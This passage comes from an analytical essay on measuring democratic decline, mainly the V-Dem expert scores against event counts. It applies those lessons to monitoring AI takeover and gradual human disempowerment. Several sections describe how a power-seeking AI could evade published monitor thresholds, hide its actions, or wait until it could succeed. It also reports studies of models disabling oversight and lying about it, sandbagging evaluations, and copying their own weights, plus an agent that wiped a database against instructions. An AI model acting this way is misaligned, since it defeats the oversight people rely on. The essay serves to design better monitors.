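The reply's most damaging evidence was the scores of individual countries. On Little and Meng's index, China had a perfect score of 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Only four of the twelve variables had data for China, and all four were easy to satisfy. China's score fell in 2018 because the country abolished presidential term limits. Turkey got its highest score, 0.95, in 1980, when the army overthrew the government.

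Little and Meng replied that they had never meant the index to score individual countries, only to summarise the world trend. This is a reasonable defence against random errors, which tend to cancel out in an average. It is weaker against missing data, because countries with falling V-Dem scores were more likely to have gaps. But that finding relies on the disputed V-Dem scores to identify which countries were declining.

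Even the factual variables took some judgement to code. Several of Little and Meng's variables came from NELDA, a dataset on elections. Its two coders agreed on 83 per cent of cases on average, but on only 58 per cent for the least reliable variable. Little and Meng accepted that the line between fact and judgement is blurred, but noted that V-Dem itself separates factual variables from expert-coded ones.

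Neither side has fully explained why rulers who weaken rights don't stay in power longer. Little and Meng suggest that voters may be punishing them for trying. In that case the expert scores and the event counts could both be right, because rulers could be attacking democracy more often without getting any better at keeping voters from removing them.

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to combine the approaches by using easily observable features of a country to predict the experts' scores. They concluded that the results supported the view that democracy had declined, but they called the changes minuscule, and Little and Meng found the trend almost identical to their own. The method also has to be trained on a large set of expert scores, so nobody could use it for disempowerment until experts had spent years rating how much control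 people have.

### An experiment on experts and a bleaker report

V-Dem researchers have since tested the mood explanation with an experiment. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88 per cent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half answered a question about the world before one about their own country, and the rest did the reverse. If thinking about the world makes experts gloomier about their own countries, those who answered the global question first should have given lower answers to the national one.

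Experts who saw the global question first rated their own country's trend at an average of 0.31, on a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial increase). The other experts averaged 0.35, and the difference was not statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues also asked about restaurant quality, which should be unrelated to democracy. Seeing the global question first lowered the average rating there from 0.71 to 0.63, a statistically significant difference. They conclude that experts can keep global trends separate from the subject they know best.

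This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment was a weak test of Little and Meng's idea. One survey question probably adds little to the years of reading about democratic decline that both groups had already done. The confidence interval for the effect on democracy ratings also runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so it includes effects as large as the one on restaurants.

Marquardt and colleagues also used the experts' actual ratings to estimate how much pessimism might affect them. They compared a simulated panel as pessimistic about the world as the real one with a panel that was equally optimistic. The predicted changes in ratings differed by 0.07 on a scale from 0 (the worst answer) to 1 (the best). They call this small, and it is small compared with the differences between countries, but so is the worldwide decline. Nord and colleagues put V-Dem's average liberal democracy score at 10 per cent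 below its 2012 peak of 0.41, a fall of about 0.04. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 0.07 concerns single ratings and the 0.04 an index, and part of the 0.07 may reflect accurate perceptions. Still, bias could account for a meaningful part of the worldwide decline even if it were too small to affect a comparison between Norway and Belarus.

Nord and colleagues give a much bleaker picture than the averages that started the dispute. They counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 per cent of the world's people living in autocracies. They found 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in one year, while its electoral scores stayed stable.

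In a V-Dem press release, Staffan Lindberg, the report's editor, called the American midterm elections of November 2026 "a critical test" of whether elections would deteriorate too. A measure that counts governing parties' losses would score any defeat for the president's party as a healthy sign, whereas experts rating 2026 will also consider how fair the campaign was.

The size of the decline also depends on how researchers weight the countries. If every country counts equally, democracy has fallen by 10 per cent, to its 1995 level, but if countries are weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 per cent, to its 1978 level. Someone measuring control over AI would have to make a similar choice. If people in the two or three countries with the most powerful AI companies lost control, an average of 200 equally weighted countries would hardly change, even though the loss might affect everyone.

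### Averages, weakest links and substitutes

An index also needs a rule for combining its parts. In a 2002 critique that Knutsen and colleagues draw on, Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen complained that many democracy indices used simple default rules without justifying them. The rule should follow from the concept being measured. Averaging, for example, lets a good score for the courts compensate for the absence of free elections, which is wrong if free elections are necessary for democracy. Munck and Verkuilen recommended multiplying the scores for necessary attributes, so that a zero on any of them gives a total of zero.

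The political scientist Gary Goertz distinguishes a concept's necessary conditions from parts that can substitute for each other. A car needs both an engine and wheels, so its weaker part determines whether it moves. A house needs only one good heater to stay warm, whether a gas boiler or a heat pump. Necessary conditions are joined by "and", which in practice means taking the lowest score or multiplying the scores. Substitutes are joined by "or", which means taking the highest score or checking whether any part is good enough.

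Suppose researchers score people's control over three institutions in two countries, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Country A scores 0.9 for both elections and courts but 0.15 for the civil service, which follows an AI system that hardly anyone can overrule. Country B scores 0.6 for all three.

| Rule | Country A | Country B | More control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | 0.60 | A |
| Weakest institution | 0.15 | 0.60 | B |
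| Either-or: at least one institution scores 0.5 or more | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Half average, half product | 0.39 | 0.41 | B, narrowly |

The last row is a simplified version of V-Dem's method. Its electoral democracy index averages an additive and a multiplicative index of suffrage, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Averaging is a compromise between treating these parts as necessary and letting them compensate for one another. This is sensible if researchers disagree about the concept, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because a score of 0.39 could describe country A or a country with mediocre scores throughout.

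The right aggregation rule for collective control depends on whether one institution can make up for lost control over another. If courts in country A can order the civil service to ignore the AI system, and the civil service obeys, then the courts are a partial substitute and the average is roughly right. If the civil service also prepares the evidence that the courts rely on, control over the civil service is closer to a necessary condition.

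The either-or rule in the administrative disempowerment question works in the opposite direction from the one in the table, because it counts losses. If losing any one institution is enough for disempowerment, people have control only if they keep every institution. An alarm set to go off when any institution falls below 0.2 would go off for country A but not for country B. The question's criteria make sense as measures of lost collective control only if nothing else can make up for a loss on any one of them, such as restricted internet access. That is hard to believe for most of the criteria.

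### When people know what the monitor counts

Rulers can adapt to a measure once they know what it counts. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a test for election fraud that examines the second digits of official results. Officials who invent results tend to choose some digits too often. After researchers discuss the test in public, officials can randomise those digits, and the test then detects less fraud even though the elections are no cleaner. The figures on journalists might reflect a similar adjustment. Little and Meng suggest that some rulers may have softened their tactics, which would fit more jailings and fewer murders, though they also offer other explanations.

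Published thresholds make a count easier to evade. A government seeking to avoid a "yes" on the administrative disempowerment question could keep its AI systems from banning more than 3 per cent of residents from travelling, or lift each ban after eleven weeks and impose a new one later. An AI system trying to gain control could read the same criteria and plan around them. It might also run the databases that supply the count, which autocrats have only sometimes been able to do.

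Experts are harder to fool in this way because V-Dem asks them about a condition, such as how free the press is, rather than about one sign of it. If a ruler stops jailing editors and has friends buy their newspapers instead, experts can lower the rating without anyone rewriting the question. But there is a risk that experts' standards will drift. That risk could be worse for AI than for democracy, since experts who read about a more capable model every month may start to see a loss of human control in ordinary software.

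V-Dem has a partial remedy for changes in experts' standards. Since 2020 it has asked new experts to rate selected dates going back to 1900, so that they judge recent years against a longer history. A panel on AI could also rate the same ten invented countries every year, mixed in with the real ones. If the average rating for the invented countries fell by 0.05, the experts' standards would have changed by about that much, since the countries wouldn't have changed. This would address Little and Meng's concern more directly than the tests so far, provided the experts didn't repeat their earlier answers from memory.

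Little and Meng look at whether rulers stay in power, which suggests another way to protect an indicator from gaming. A ruler can easily stop stuffing ballot boxes but doesn't want to leave office, so an indicator that tracks who holds office is hard to game. For disempowerment, the equivalent would be an indicator of whether people get their way when they disagree with an AI system or its owner. Someone who wants control can't fake a good result for long without repeatedly giving way on decisions that matter.

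### Borrowing an index for a forecast about AI

Instead of building a new index, a forecaster can borrow one. McCaslin and colleagues did this in another of their questions, coded HS30b. The expert behind it had described powerful AI systems "wrecking important social equilibria/institutions (like democracies)" while people responded inadequately or didn't care. The question writers turned this into two conditions, both of which must hold by 2030. One AI system must pass a set of tests for artificial general intelligence, meaning ability across a wide range of tasks. At least one of five signs of social decline must also appear:

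- a net movement of at least two million people from democratic to autocratic rule, according to V-Dem's scores;
- a drop of 15 percentage points in the share of Americans who have friends or relatives they can count on;
- a 30 per cent drop in trust in the police, the political system or the legal system in the European Union countries that belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries;
- twice as many riots and attacks on civilians worldwide as in 2022;
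- false or misleading information in at least half of one month's articles from the three most widely read online news sources.

The V-Dem threshold is far too low. Two million people are about 0.02 per cent of the world's population, so reclassifying one country the size of Slovenia would be enough. According to Nord and colleagues, the share of people living in autocracies rose from 50 per cent in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025. At today's population, that is an average of almost 100 million people a year, or two million a week. But the total moves in jumps, and India's reclassification alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the rise.

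The world may well have passed the threshold already. *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* (Science News, 2024) reported V-Dem's figure of 5.7 billion people living in autocracies in 2023, and the figure for 2025 is 6 billion. The increase of 300 million is 150 times the threshold, although part of it comes from births in countries that were autocracies throughout. Part may also come from rescoring. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, including the scores for past years, so a country's classification as a democracy or autocracy can change even if nothing has happened there. The question doesn't specify which edition of the data to use, or a starting year for this sign.

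Since any one of the five signs is enough, the easiest one almost guarantees that the social condition holds. This makes HS30b little more than a question about whether artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2030. The question again leaves out the inadequate human response. It also doesn't require AI to have caused the decline, so a military coup in a small country could satisfy the half meant to detect AI wrecking democracies.

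These faults come from the threshold and the missing attribution clause, not from V-Dem's index. A better version could use the share of people rather than the number, specify a single edition of the data, and require a change well beyond the trend of the past 20 years. It could also follow V-Dem's *Methodology*, which treats a change in a score as real if the uncertainty ranges before and after don't overlap. A panel would still have to judge whether AI was responsible.

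### Free elections and officials who follow AI advice

Even a well-chosen threshold would be useless if the index did not measure the kind of loss AI brings. Suppose a country keeps fair elections, a free press and several strong parties, but ministers and legislators of every party consult the same AI system on their decisions and follow its recommendations. Nobody forces them to, but few could still do the work without it.

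This country would satisfy all four of Przeworski's rules, and regular changes of government would make it look especially secure. It would also do very well on Little and Meng's indicators, because governing parties would keep losing elections and leaving office. Its score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index would probably stay near the maximum, since adults can vote, elections are clean, and people can organise and say what they like. The part of the index on elected officials records whether and how people reach office, not how they make decisions once there.

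V-Dem defines electoral democracy more broadly than that. As Nord and colleagues describe it, the definition requires elected officials to "wield political power de facto", meaning in practice and not just in law. An expert could reasonably think that ministers who can't depart from a machine's advice fail this requirement, but none of the index's five parts measures this directly. In Adcock and Collier's terms, the indicators miss a loss of power that the definition covers.

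V-Dem's liberal democracy index is more promising, because it includes how well legislatures and courts check the government. It registered the weakening of the American Congress in 2025 while elections held steady, so it can detect lost control between elections. But in that case experts could see a president taking power from the legislature. If ministers and legislators all follow the same AI system, they will seldom disagree, and experts may mistake the lack of conflict for consensus. Both sides in the dispute over backsliding could therefore report a healthy democracy, and better correction for coder bias wouldn't help, because the problem would be construct underrepresentation.

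V-Dem could fill the gap with a new question modelled on its question about political killings. A rating of 0 might mean that officials can't in practice reject an AI system's recommendations, and a rating of 4 that officials regularly change or reject them and could govern without the system. But the experts would need information that outsiders rarely have. A scholar of Danish politics knows the parties and the courts but probably not how a ministry in Copenhagen drafts its decisions.

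Counts could supply some of that information. Little and Meng propose asking experts to collect facts, such as the share of the media that the state owns, as well as give opinions. For AI advice, the facts could include how many recommendations officials changed, how long they spent on each one, and how many staff could still do the work unaided. None of these would be enough alone, since officials might accept 99 per cent of recommendations because they were good. But an expert who also knew what happened when a ministry switched the system off for a month could give a rating that other experts could check.

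## Checking the events against an AI takeover

Disempowerment is hard to measure in a country whose ministers all follow one AI system's advice, because nothing visible happens. A takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, should be easier to notice, but counting frozen accounts and blocked votes will reveal it in time only if the systems cause such events before they have taken power and someone can still count them.

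### Official definitions of loss of control

Governments usually discuss takeover as "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, applies the term to scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The January 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a system that people could stop at enormous expense would count, but the new wording includes such a system.

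The report distinguishes two forms of loss of control. In the *active* form, AI systems undermine human control, for example by disabling oversight or hiding what they do. In the *passive* form, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control. The report's section on loss of control concentrates on the active form, which it describes as likely only if a system can undermine control, tends to do so, and has enough access to do harm.

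Active loss of control is broader than takeover. Suppose a program copies itself onto rented servers in twenty countries, and engineers spend years and billions of dollars removing it. This would be an active loss of control, because the program operated outside anyone's control and regaining control was extremely costly. It would not be a takeover, because people kept collective control of their society through elected governments in all twenty countries.

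The official definition also excludes many events that the administrative disempowerment question could count, such as mass deletions from a voter roll by software that follows officials' instructions.

Other official definitions are looser. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, even if the loss is temporary. A bill in the US Senate would include any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which could apply to a recipe chatbot that gives tax advice.

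### Severity and persistence

In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to make these definitions comparable. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost.

They placed the 12 on two axes. *Severity* is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. From the results they derived three degrees:

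- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. For example, a coding system recently wiped a company's database after its users had told it not to change anything.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can contain it. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people manage to take it offline.
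- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible. The four scenarios here all end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues think deviation shouldn't count as loss of control. The European definition, read literally, covers deviation and so would already apply to the wiped database. But they argue that its drafters meant something more serious, because the code lists loss of control as a "systemic" risk with a significant impact on the EU market. They read the January 2025 definition as covering bounded loss of control and, at its extreme, strict loss of control. The 2026 wording fits their scale even better, because "extremely costly" matches the bounded degree and "impossible" matches the strict one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework on that distinction and notes that an irreversible loss of control could leave humanity alive but completely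 marginalised.

The scale has trouble with exactly that outcome. Stix and colleagues used economic cost as a proxy for severity, with the score

100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

so that a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. A loss of $1.4 billion, which they adapted from an American threshold for national-level events, scores 62 and marks the top of deviation. They then used the same cost estimate for persistence, because the scenarios rarely contained enough detail for a separate one. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and the graph can't show a loss that is cheap but irreversible.

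In a silent takeover, where AI systems hold all the power but daily life continues, the economy might even grow. With no economic cost, the takeover would score lower than the wiped database. Stix and colleagues accept that their proxy is imperfect, and they exclude human disempowerment from their work because it is so uncertain. Their scale is best read as a measure of how disastrous an event is.

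The administrative disempowerment question uses duration, whereas Stix and colleagues use difficulty. A restriction can last a long time and still be easy to reverse, such as a travel ban that a government chooses to keep for a year although an official could lift it in an afternoon. It is also possible that an AI system nobody can stop might not ban anyone from travelling.

### Why a takeover could leave the count at zero

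An AI system trying to gain power would have good reason to avoid the events in the question. Freezing a million accounts would alert banks, courts and journalists while people could still switch the system off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the ability to conceal behaviour from oversight among the capabilities that a system would probably need to cause loss of control. A system would probably fail without this ability, and one that had it would leave the accounts alone. A forecaster should therefore expect a count of zero before a takeover, whether the system is harmless or is dangerous and competent.

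The seizure of power might also happen too quickly to meet the question's criteria. Barrett and colleagues describe how the literature distinguishes *decisive* loss of control, which is fast and overt, from *accumulative* loss, which builds up over years. Four of the five criteria require a restriction to last at least three months, and two of those require a year. If AI systems seized a country in October 2029, the deadline could pass before any restriction had lasted long enough.

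After a takeover, AI systems that nobody could remove might not need such restrictions. If they did freeze accounts, somebody would still have to find out and publish it. Manifold's version of the question requires "credible sources" to report the event, but there may be none left if AI systems supply what newspapers print and run the national statistics office. The count would then depend on the institutions whose loss it is supposed to detect.

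Even without that rule, any judge has to learn what happened from somebody. The question McCaslin and colleagues ultimately care about is an extreme case, because it defines extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, which would leave hardly anyone to record the answer. This matters little in a forecasting study, where researchers want people's probabilities now, but it is a serious fault in an alarm.

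Some alarms send a regular signal and sound when it stops. A monitor of disempowerment could work similarly. Every three months, inspectors in ten countries could recount a sample of ballots by hand, accompany randomly chosen customers to withdraw cash, and publish what they found. If the reports stopped without explanation, that would count as a warning. An AI system that controlled communications could forge the reports, but a face-to-face inspection would be harder to fake than a database entry.

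### Failed and partial attempts

One reply is that the first AI system to seek power probably won't be the first one able to take it. Weaker systems would try earlier and fail where people could see them. Laboratory experiments give this some support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models that show such behaviour typically fail in basic ways or get caught. In one experiment, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted. Stix and colleagues similarly suggest that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events.

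The strength of this reply depends on how often attempts succeed and how often people notice the failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and people notice a share *d* of the failures. The chance that the first success comes without any noticed failure before it is

*s* ÷ [1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)].

If one takeover attempt in ten succeeds and people notice 80 per cent of failures, they will notice a failed attempt before one succeeds about 88 per cent of the time. If half of all attempts succeed, this falls to about 44 per cent. A monitor that relies on failed attempts therefore becomes less useful as AI systems become more capable.

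The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and the two sides mainly disagree about this assumption. A system that could judge its own chances would wait until it was likely to succeed, so people would see failures only from systems that had misjudged their chances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that can distinguish tests from real use, and experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Both findings make it harder to assume that a system wouldn't wait, though neither proves that it would.

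Even if failures come first, the administrative disempowerment question is badly designed to detect them. A failed attempt usually ends when people stop it, well before three months. It would leave disabled monitoring software or an unauthorised copy on a server, but every bank account would still work. The question is better suited to partial takeovers that are crude, large and slow to repair. For instance, the scenario of the locked-out administrators could meet the criterion on internet access if a tenth of the population stayed offline for three months.

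### A question about power-seeking systems

McCaslin and colleagues have another question, coded ZA50, that is aimed much more directly at takeover. It resolves positively if, by 2050, AI developers try to disable or destroy a system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, whether they choose to or a regulator forces them. They must do so after the system has autonomously done at least one of the following:

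- requisitioned a large amount of computing power;
- opened or taken control of a bank account or crypto wallet;
- tried to manipulate people into acting on its behalf;
- infiltrated the control system of infrastructure or a factory;
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons;
- taken steps to spread itself, or to get around attempts by developers or users to restrain it;
- engaged in hacking.

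This question can detect failed attempts because it has no minimum duration and doesn't require harm to a large share of a population. But "autonomously" could mean either without instructions or without human help. If a company hires a security firm to test its network and the firm's AI agent breaks in without human help, the agent has hacked autonomously only in the second sense, and the break-in is no cause for alarm.

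The word "after" causes a bigger problem, because developers eventually retire all their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. If its developer later withdrew it simply because a newer model was better, a literal judge could answer "yes". The title of Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* avoids this by specifying a shutdown "due to" power-seeking behaviour. The cost threshold excludes little, since the most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

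A "yes" under the stricter reading would mean that people noticed the behaviour and could at least try to stop it, so it would be evidence that they still had some control. In a successful takeover, the developers might never notice, or might no longer be able to act, and the answer would stay "no". The answer also depends on how careful developers are, because a company that inspects its models closely and shuts down a suspicious one will produce a "yes", while a careless company with the same model won't. Anyone using this question for monitoring would need to know how many systems developers had inspected, and how thoroughly.

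### Counting incidents from public sources

Another approach is to count smaller incidents as they happen. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes the Loss of Control Observatory, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience project that searches conversations users have posted publicly for signs of scheming or deception by AI systems. It has documented hundreds of incidents, far more than any count of national lockouts is likely to reach, so researchers can look for trends. They also don't need AI companies' cooperation.

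These incidents are possible precursors. Bollinger and colleagues say nobody has confirmed a real case of loss of control, so they have had nothing to validate their detection methods against. In one incident they discuss, from December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent was given a routine bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. On Stix and colleagues' scale this looks like a deviation, and the agent may simply have chosen a terrible way to do what it was told.

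Counts from public posts are biased by what people notice and choose to share. A user may post a chatbot's outrageous lie because it is funny, but ignore an agent that quietly gives itself access to another folder. The count also grows as more people use AI, even if the systems' behaviour doesn't change. Correcting for this requires the total number of conversations, which companies know and outsiders usually don't. Public sources also contain little about systems that run on an organisation's own machines.

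The most troubling bias could make the count fall as control weakens. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, the people in charge check their work less critically and lose track of what they have done. Suppose agents overstep their instructions 1,000 times in a month, and users notice 30 per cent of the cases and post half of those. The observatory could find 150 incidents. A year later the agents overstep 2,000 times in a month, but users notice only 10 per cent of the cases and still post half of those. The observatory could then find 100 incidents, a third fewer, although the number of cases has doubled.

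Researchers could estimate the reporting rate by planting harmless violations. If they had agents break minor rules 200 times during ordinary work, and six of those cases reached the public count, the rate would be about 3 per cent. Repeating the test each year would show whether users were becoming less watchful.

Bollinger and colleagues also recommend monitoring traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, because an agent doing advanced reasoning has to send its requests there. This wouldn't depend on users noticing a problem, but the providers hold the best data. Reports under California's Senate Bill 53 could fill some of the gaps in public sources, since the critical safety incidents that developers should report include loss of control.

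The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes graded warning levels, which suit its view that loss of control will probably emerge gradually. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures don't work. The lower levels could be useful in practice, but anyone who announced level 5 would have to do so through institutions that had survived it.

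### What the experiments support

If researchers knew whether AI systems would hide their attempts to gain power, they could say which of these counts to trust. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. It assesses whether each study's test measured the intended property, covered all of it, and applied to real use. Overall, it rates loss of control "weakly plausible", which means that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious gaps, not that the risk is small.

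None of the studies did well on whether its results would apply to real use. That may never change for some dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would, for example, release a self-replicating system to see how far it spread. The review covers only active loss of control. It also covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it may understate what current models can do.

Situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, is directly relevant to whether the system would wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that leading models were starting to show this ability reliably. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible", partly because the tests don't distinguish a model's knowledge of itself from text it has memorised. More generous scoring could change the rating to "weakly plausible". The experiments so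 far can't show whether a capable system would hide its intentions, and Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents may not be detectable or attributable after deployment.

### How expert surveys word the outcome

With so little direct evidence, many people turn to surveys of AI researchers. The best known are by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents had already estimated the chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad effects, with human extinction as an example. To find out how much of that chance came from extinction or something comparable, AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

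Each respondent got one of three versions:

- When the cause was "future AI advances", 1,321 people gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.
- When the question added "within the next 100 years", 655 people gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent.
- When the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10 per cent.

These answers are inconsistent. AI advances could cause the outcome because humans can't control AI, but also because people misuse AI that they do control. The narrower question should therefore get a probability no higher than the broader one, but its median was twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a specific cause may have helped people imagine the outcome. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move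 a median from 5% to 10%.

The time limit made little difference. The means differ by 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points if answers were about equally spread out in both groups, so chance could plausibly account for the gap. Respondents may have expected any catastrophe to come within a century, or they may not have thought much about the date.

The wording also combines extinction and disempowerment in one number. Someone who puts extinction at 9 per cent and disempowerment without extinction at 1 per cent should give the same answer as someone who puts them at 1 and 9 per cent, so the results don't show how likely researchers think disempowerment is.

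The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" sets a far higher threshold than anything in the administrative disempowerment question, where most restrictions need to last only months or a year. It also leaves respondents to decide, based on their own values, whether the silent takeover counts. A person who thinks that life under benevolent machines would be good may not consider it as severe as extinction, and would leave it out. Another person with the same expectations about AI might include it because humanity would never decide its own future again. Many respondents may not have considered the distinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know machine learning well but have had limited exposure to basic ideas in AI safety.

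Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a different criticism, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The doubled median shows that wording can influence answers, but not which version comes closest to what researchers believe.

The 2023 survey was still a standard point of comparison in March 2026, when *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 per cent. But the audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of giving a number, and answered a question that included the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Two years of rapid progress in AI had also passed. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show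 how much opinion has changed.

These surveys are therefore a poor standard for checking a count of lockouts or shutdowns. A better survey would have separate questions on extinction, an irreversible loss of collective control that people survive, and a loss of control that they could reverse at great cost. It would also specify that the second outcome counts even if people live well afterwards.

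## Checking the events against gradual erosion of human influence

In a takeover, AI systems act to gain power, so an observer can look for those actions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose its influence without any such action, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Companies, governments and individuals would hand work to AI because it is better or cheaper, and institutions would gradually stop depending on people.

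### Institutions that need people

Economies and states broadly give people what they want, though never completely. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also serve people because they can't function without human labour and thought. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

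A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because she earns wages too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent goes to workers. If AI did most work more cheaply than people, wages would no longer support that spending, and companies would have less reason to make what most people want. Firms that kept close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them easier to replace.

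States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government can't treat the families of its soldiers too badly, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and if machines replace police officers who might refuse an order.

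Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that ruins its followers eventually loses them. That limit weakens if AI systems produce, spread and consume much of a society's culture. A small example is "Sydney", the volatile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

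Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one, because influence between institutions can work against people as easily as for them. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to shape both laws and attitudes. Even a well-meant correction can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend for their money on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

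### Why the count could stay at zero

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome *relative disempowerment*. In it, people grow richer, crime falls and public services improve, but human decisions matter less and less. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Nobody loses the vote or a bank account, so none of this would count under the administrative disempowerment question.

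A point of no return could exist without any event to mark it. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines governments that keep moving money and staff from long-term planning to whatever crisis has the public's attention. Experts leave, officials delegate more to AI, and eventually nobody will pay to rebuild the lost skills. The loss might become irreversible when one economist resigns. In Sahoo's simulations this takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from observed governments, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how fast it would work.

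The count could stay at zero even in what Kulveit and colleagues call *absolute disempowerment*, where people struggle to meet basic needs. AI companies might outbid households for land and energy until most families couldn't afford a home. The housing criterion requires AI systems to "legally restrict" access, and neither a high price nor losing a job to a machine is a legal restriction. The assets criterion wouldn't be met either if a person had no savings, because she would have no assets for an AI system to keep from her.

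Some of the listed events could still happen late in the process. A state that no longer needed its citizens could withdraw their rights with little risk to itself, and travel bans or cancelled votes might follow. These events would result from a loss of influence that had happened years earlier, so anyone who monitored only these events would raise the alarm after people had lost most of their power to respond.

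### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out how societies react to technology. The scenarios include feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. Jedlička's counterexamples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and the American screenwriters whose union demanded rules on AI in 2023. Differences between institutions, such as strong worker protection in the European Union and Communist Party control in China, could also cause AI to spread differently in each place, which makes a single worldwide decline in human influence less likely.

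Predictions can also affect whether they come true. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction of disempowerment could instead prompt people to prevent it. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before a revolt interrupted them.

It is a little unfair to say that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers, because they partly answered this criticism in advance. They expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion, and they expect countries that hold back from AI to fall behind those that don't. They also think intervention is possible and discuss ways to do it.

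Their thesis also suggests a stronger reply. Film studios negotiate with striking writers because they need scripts. All of Jedlička's historical cases come from societies that needed their people, so they can't show that resistance would work once that need was gone. But people wouldn't lose their leverage overnight, and they could organise while employers and governments still depended on them. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, and there is little historical evidence on that. The critique gives good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth or uniform, but it does less to undermine the mechanism.

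A monitor that records only the spread of AI will miss people's successes in limiting it, such as union contracts, repealed laws and systems that city councils have withdrawn. A warning that works will also look like a false alarm. If a monitor raised the alarm in 2028 and parliaments responded, critics in 2035 could point out that nothing had happened.

### The proposed metrics

Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence in each part of society. Four of their suggestions are specific enough to test for Messick's two faults.

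| Metric | What it leaves out | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
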